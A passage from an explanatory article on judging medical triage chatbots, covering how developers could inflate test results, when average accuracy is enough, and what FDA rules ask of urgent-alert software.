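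Meeting a limit on misses does not always require more false alarms. In the psychiatric study, chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more. But adjusting how each chatbot's answers translated into urgency levels improved accuracy without reducing sensitivity to emergencies. The researchers tested the adjustment on reworded versions of the same cases, so it might work less well on new ones.

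### How a developer could game each measure

The simplest way for A's developer to make A look better is to add easy routine messages to the test, which raises its average accuracy. The developer could also merge emergencies with urgent messages. A would then be right about 92.8% of the merged group and B about 92.0%, so A would win on worst-group accuracy, where it had previously lost. On a cost-weighted score, any weight below 18.5 would also put A ahead.

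A developer can use different tricks to meet a limit on misses. It can narrow the definition of an emergency, fill the test with textbook cases, make the system send far too many patients to hospital, or keep testing until the system passes. A system that misses exactly 5% of emergencies has about a 4% chance of passing the 400-case test, but about a 30% chance of passing at least one of ten fresh tests. The hospital should ask how many tests the developer ran, and preferably run its own.

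A company could also inflate its test results by giving a language model instructions in the test that it leaves out of the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 90.0%, by telling GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition was from how soon someone must see the patient. Theirs was an honest experiment, and the figure comes from a single run. The test should use exactly the version that patients will get.

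### When the average alone is enough

If A caught 96% of emergencies instead of 50%, it would be better than B at every level. It would then score higher on the average, on worst-group accuracy and under any sensible set of weights, so the hospital could use the average to choose between A and B. It would still need the other measures to decide whether A was safe to use.

The average is also enough when no error is much worse than another, as with film recommendations. Suppose the same 100,000 messages went to an online shop, and the 500 "emergencies" were from customers whose parcels were late. Few shops would accept 18 extra mistakes to catch one late parcel. A would be the right choice, and the shop could see that from average accuracy without a special test.

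### What American regulators ask for

Federal rules already require much of this combination for software that alerts doctors to urgent scans. Section 892.2080, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers software that notifies clinicians about time-sensitive images. The software may not remove any scan from the normal queue, so a doctor still reads the ones it misses, only later. Among other things, the manufacturer must provide:

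- test protocols and datasets specified in advance, to assess whether the software really helps, for example by getting urgent scans read sooner
- enough cases from important groups, such as patients with related diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance and a confidence interval for each
- results for the software on its own
- a hazard analysis, and system tests with pass/fail criteria
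- labelling that describes when the software may fail, and summarises its accuracy with the statistical uncertainty and results by subgroup

The rule sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't require anyone to state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A manufacturer of system A could supply every item on the list. Reviewers could see the 50% miss rate if emergencies were one of the groups, but the rule would not disqualify the system.

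Section 892.2090, issued in June 2025, covers software that detects and diagnoses disease in images. It requires the test set to represent typical patients and lets manufacturers oversample only to include enough cases from important groups. This allows the hospital's 400 emergencies but not extra cases chosen because the software classifies them easily.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 would extend similar expectations to AI-enabled devices in general. It recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates, results by subgroup (including disease severity), and separate results for each alarm threshold that users can select. It also asks for a risk assessment that covers both normal operation and faults, and a bad update would belong in that assessment. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft also calls for validation at sites other than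 those that supplied the training data. The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA has so far only asked questions about devices built on generative AI, which would include a triage chatbot if the agency regulated it as a device. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* invited comments until 19 October 2026 on how to assess the risks of such devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency stressed that the paper was for discussion and did not set out what evidence it would expect from manufacturers.
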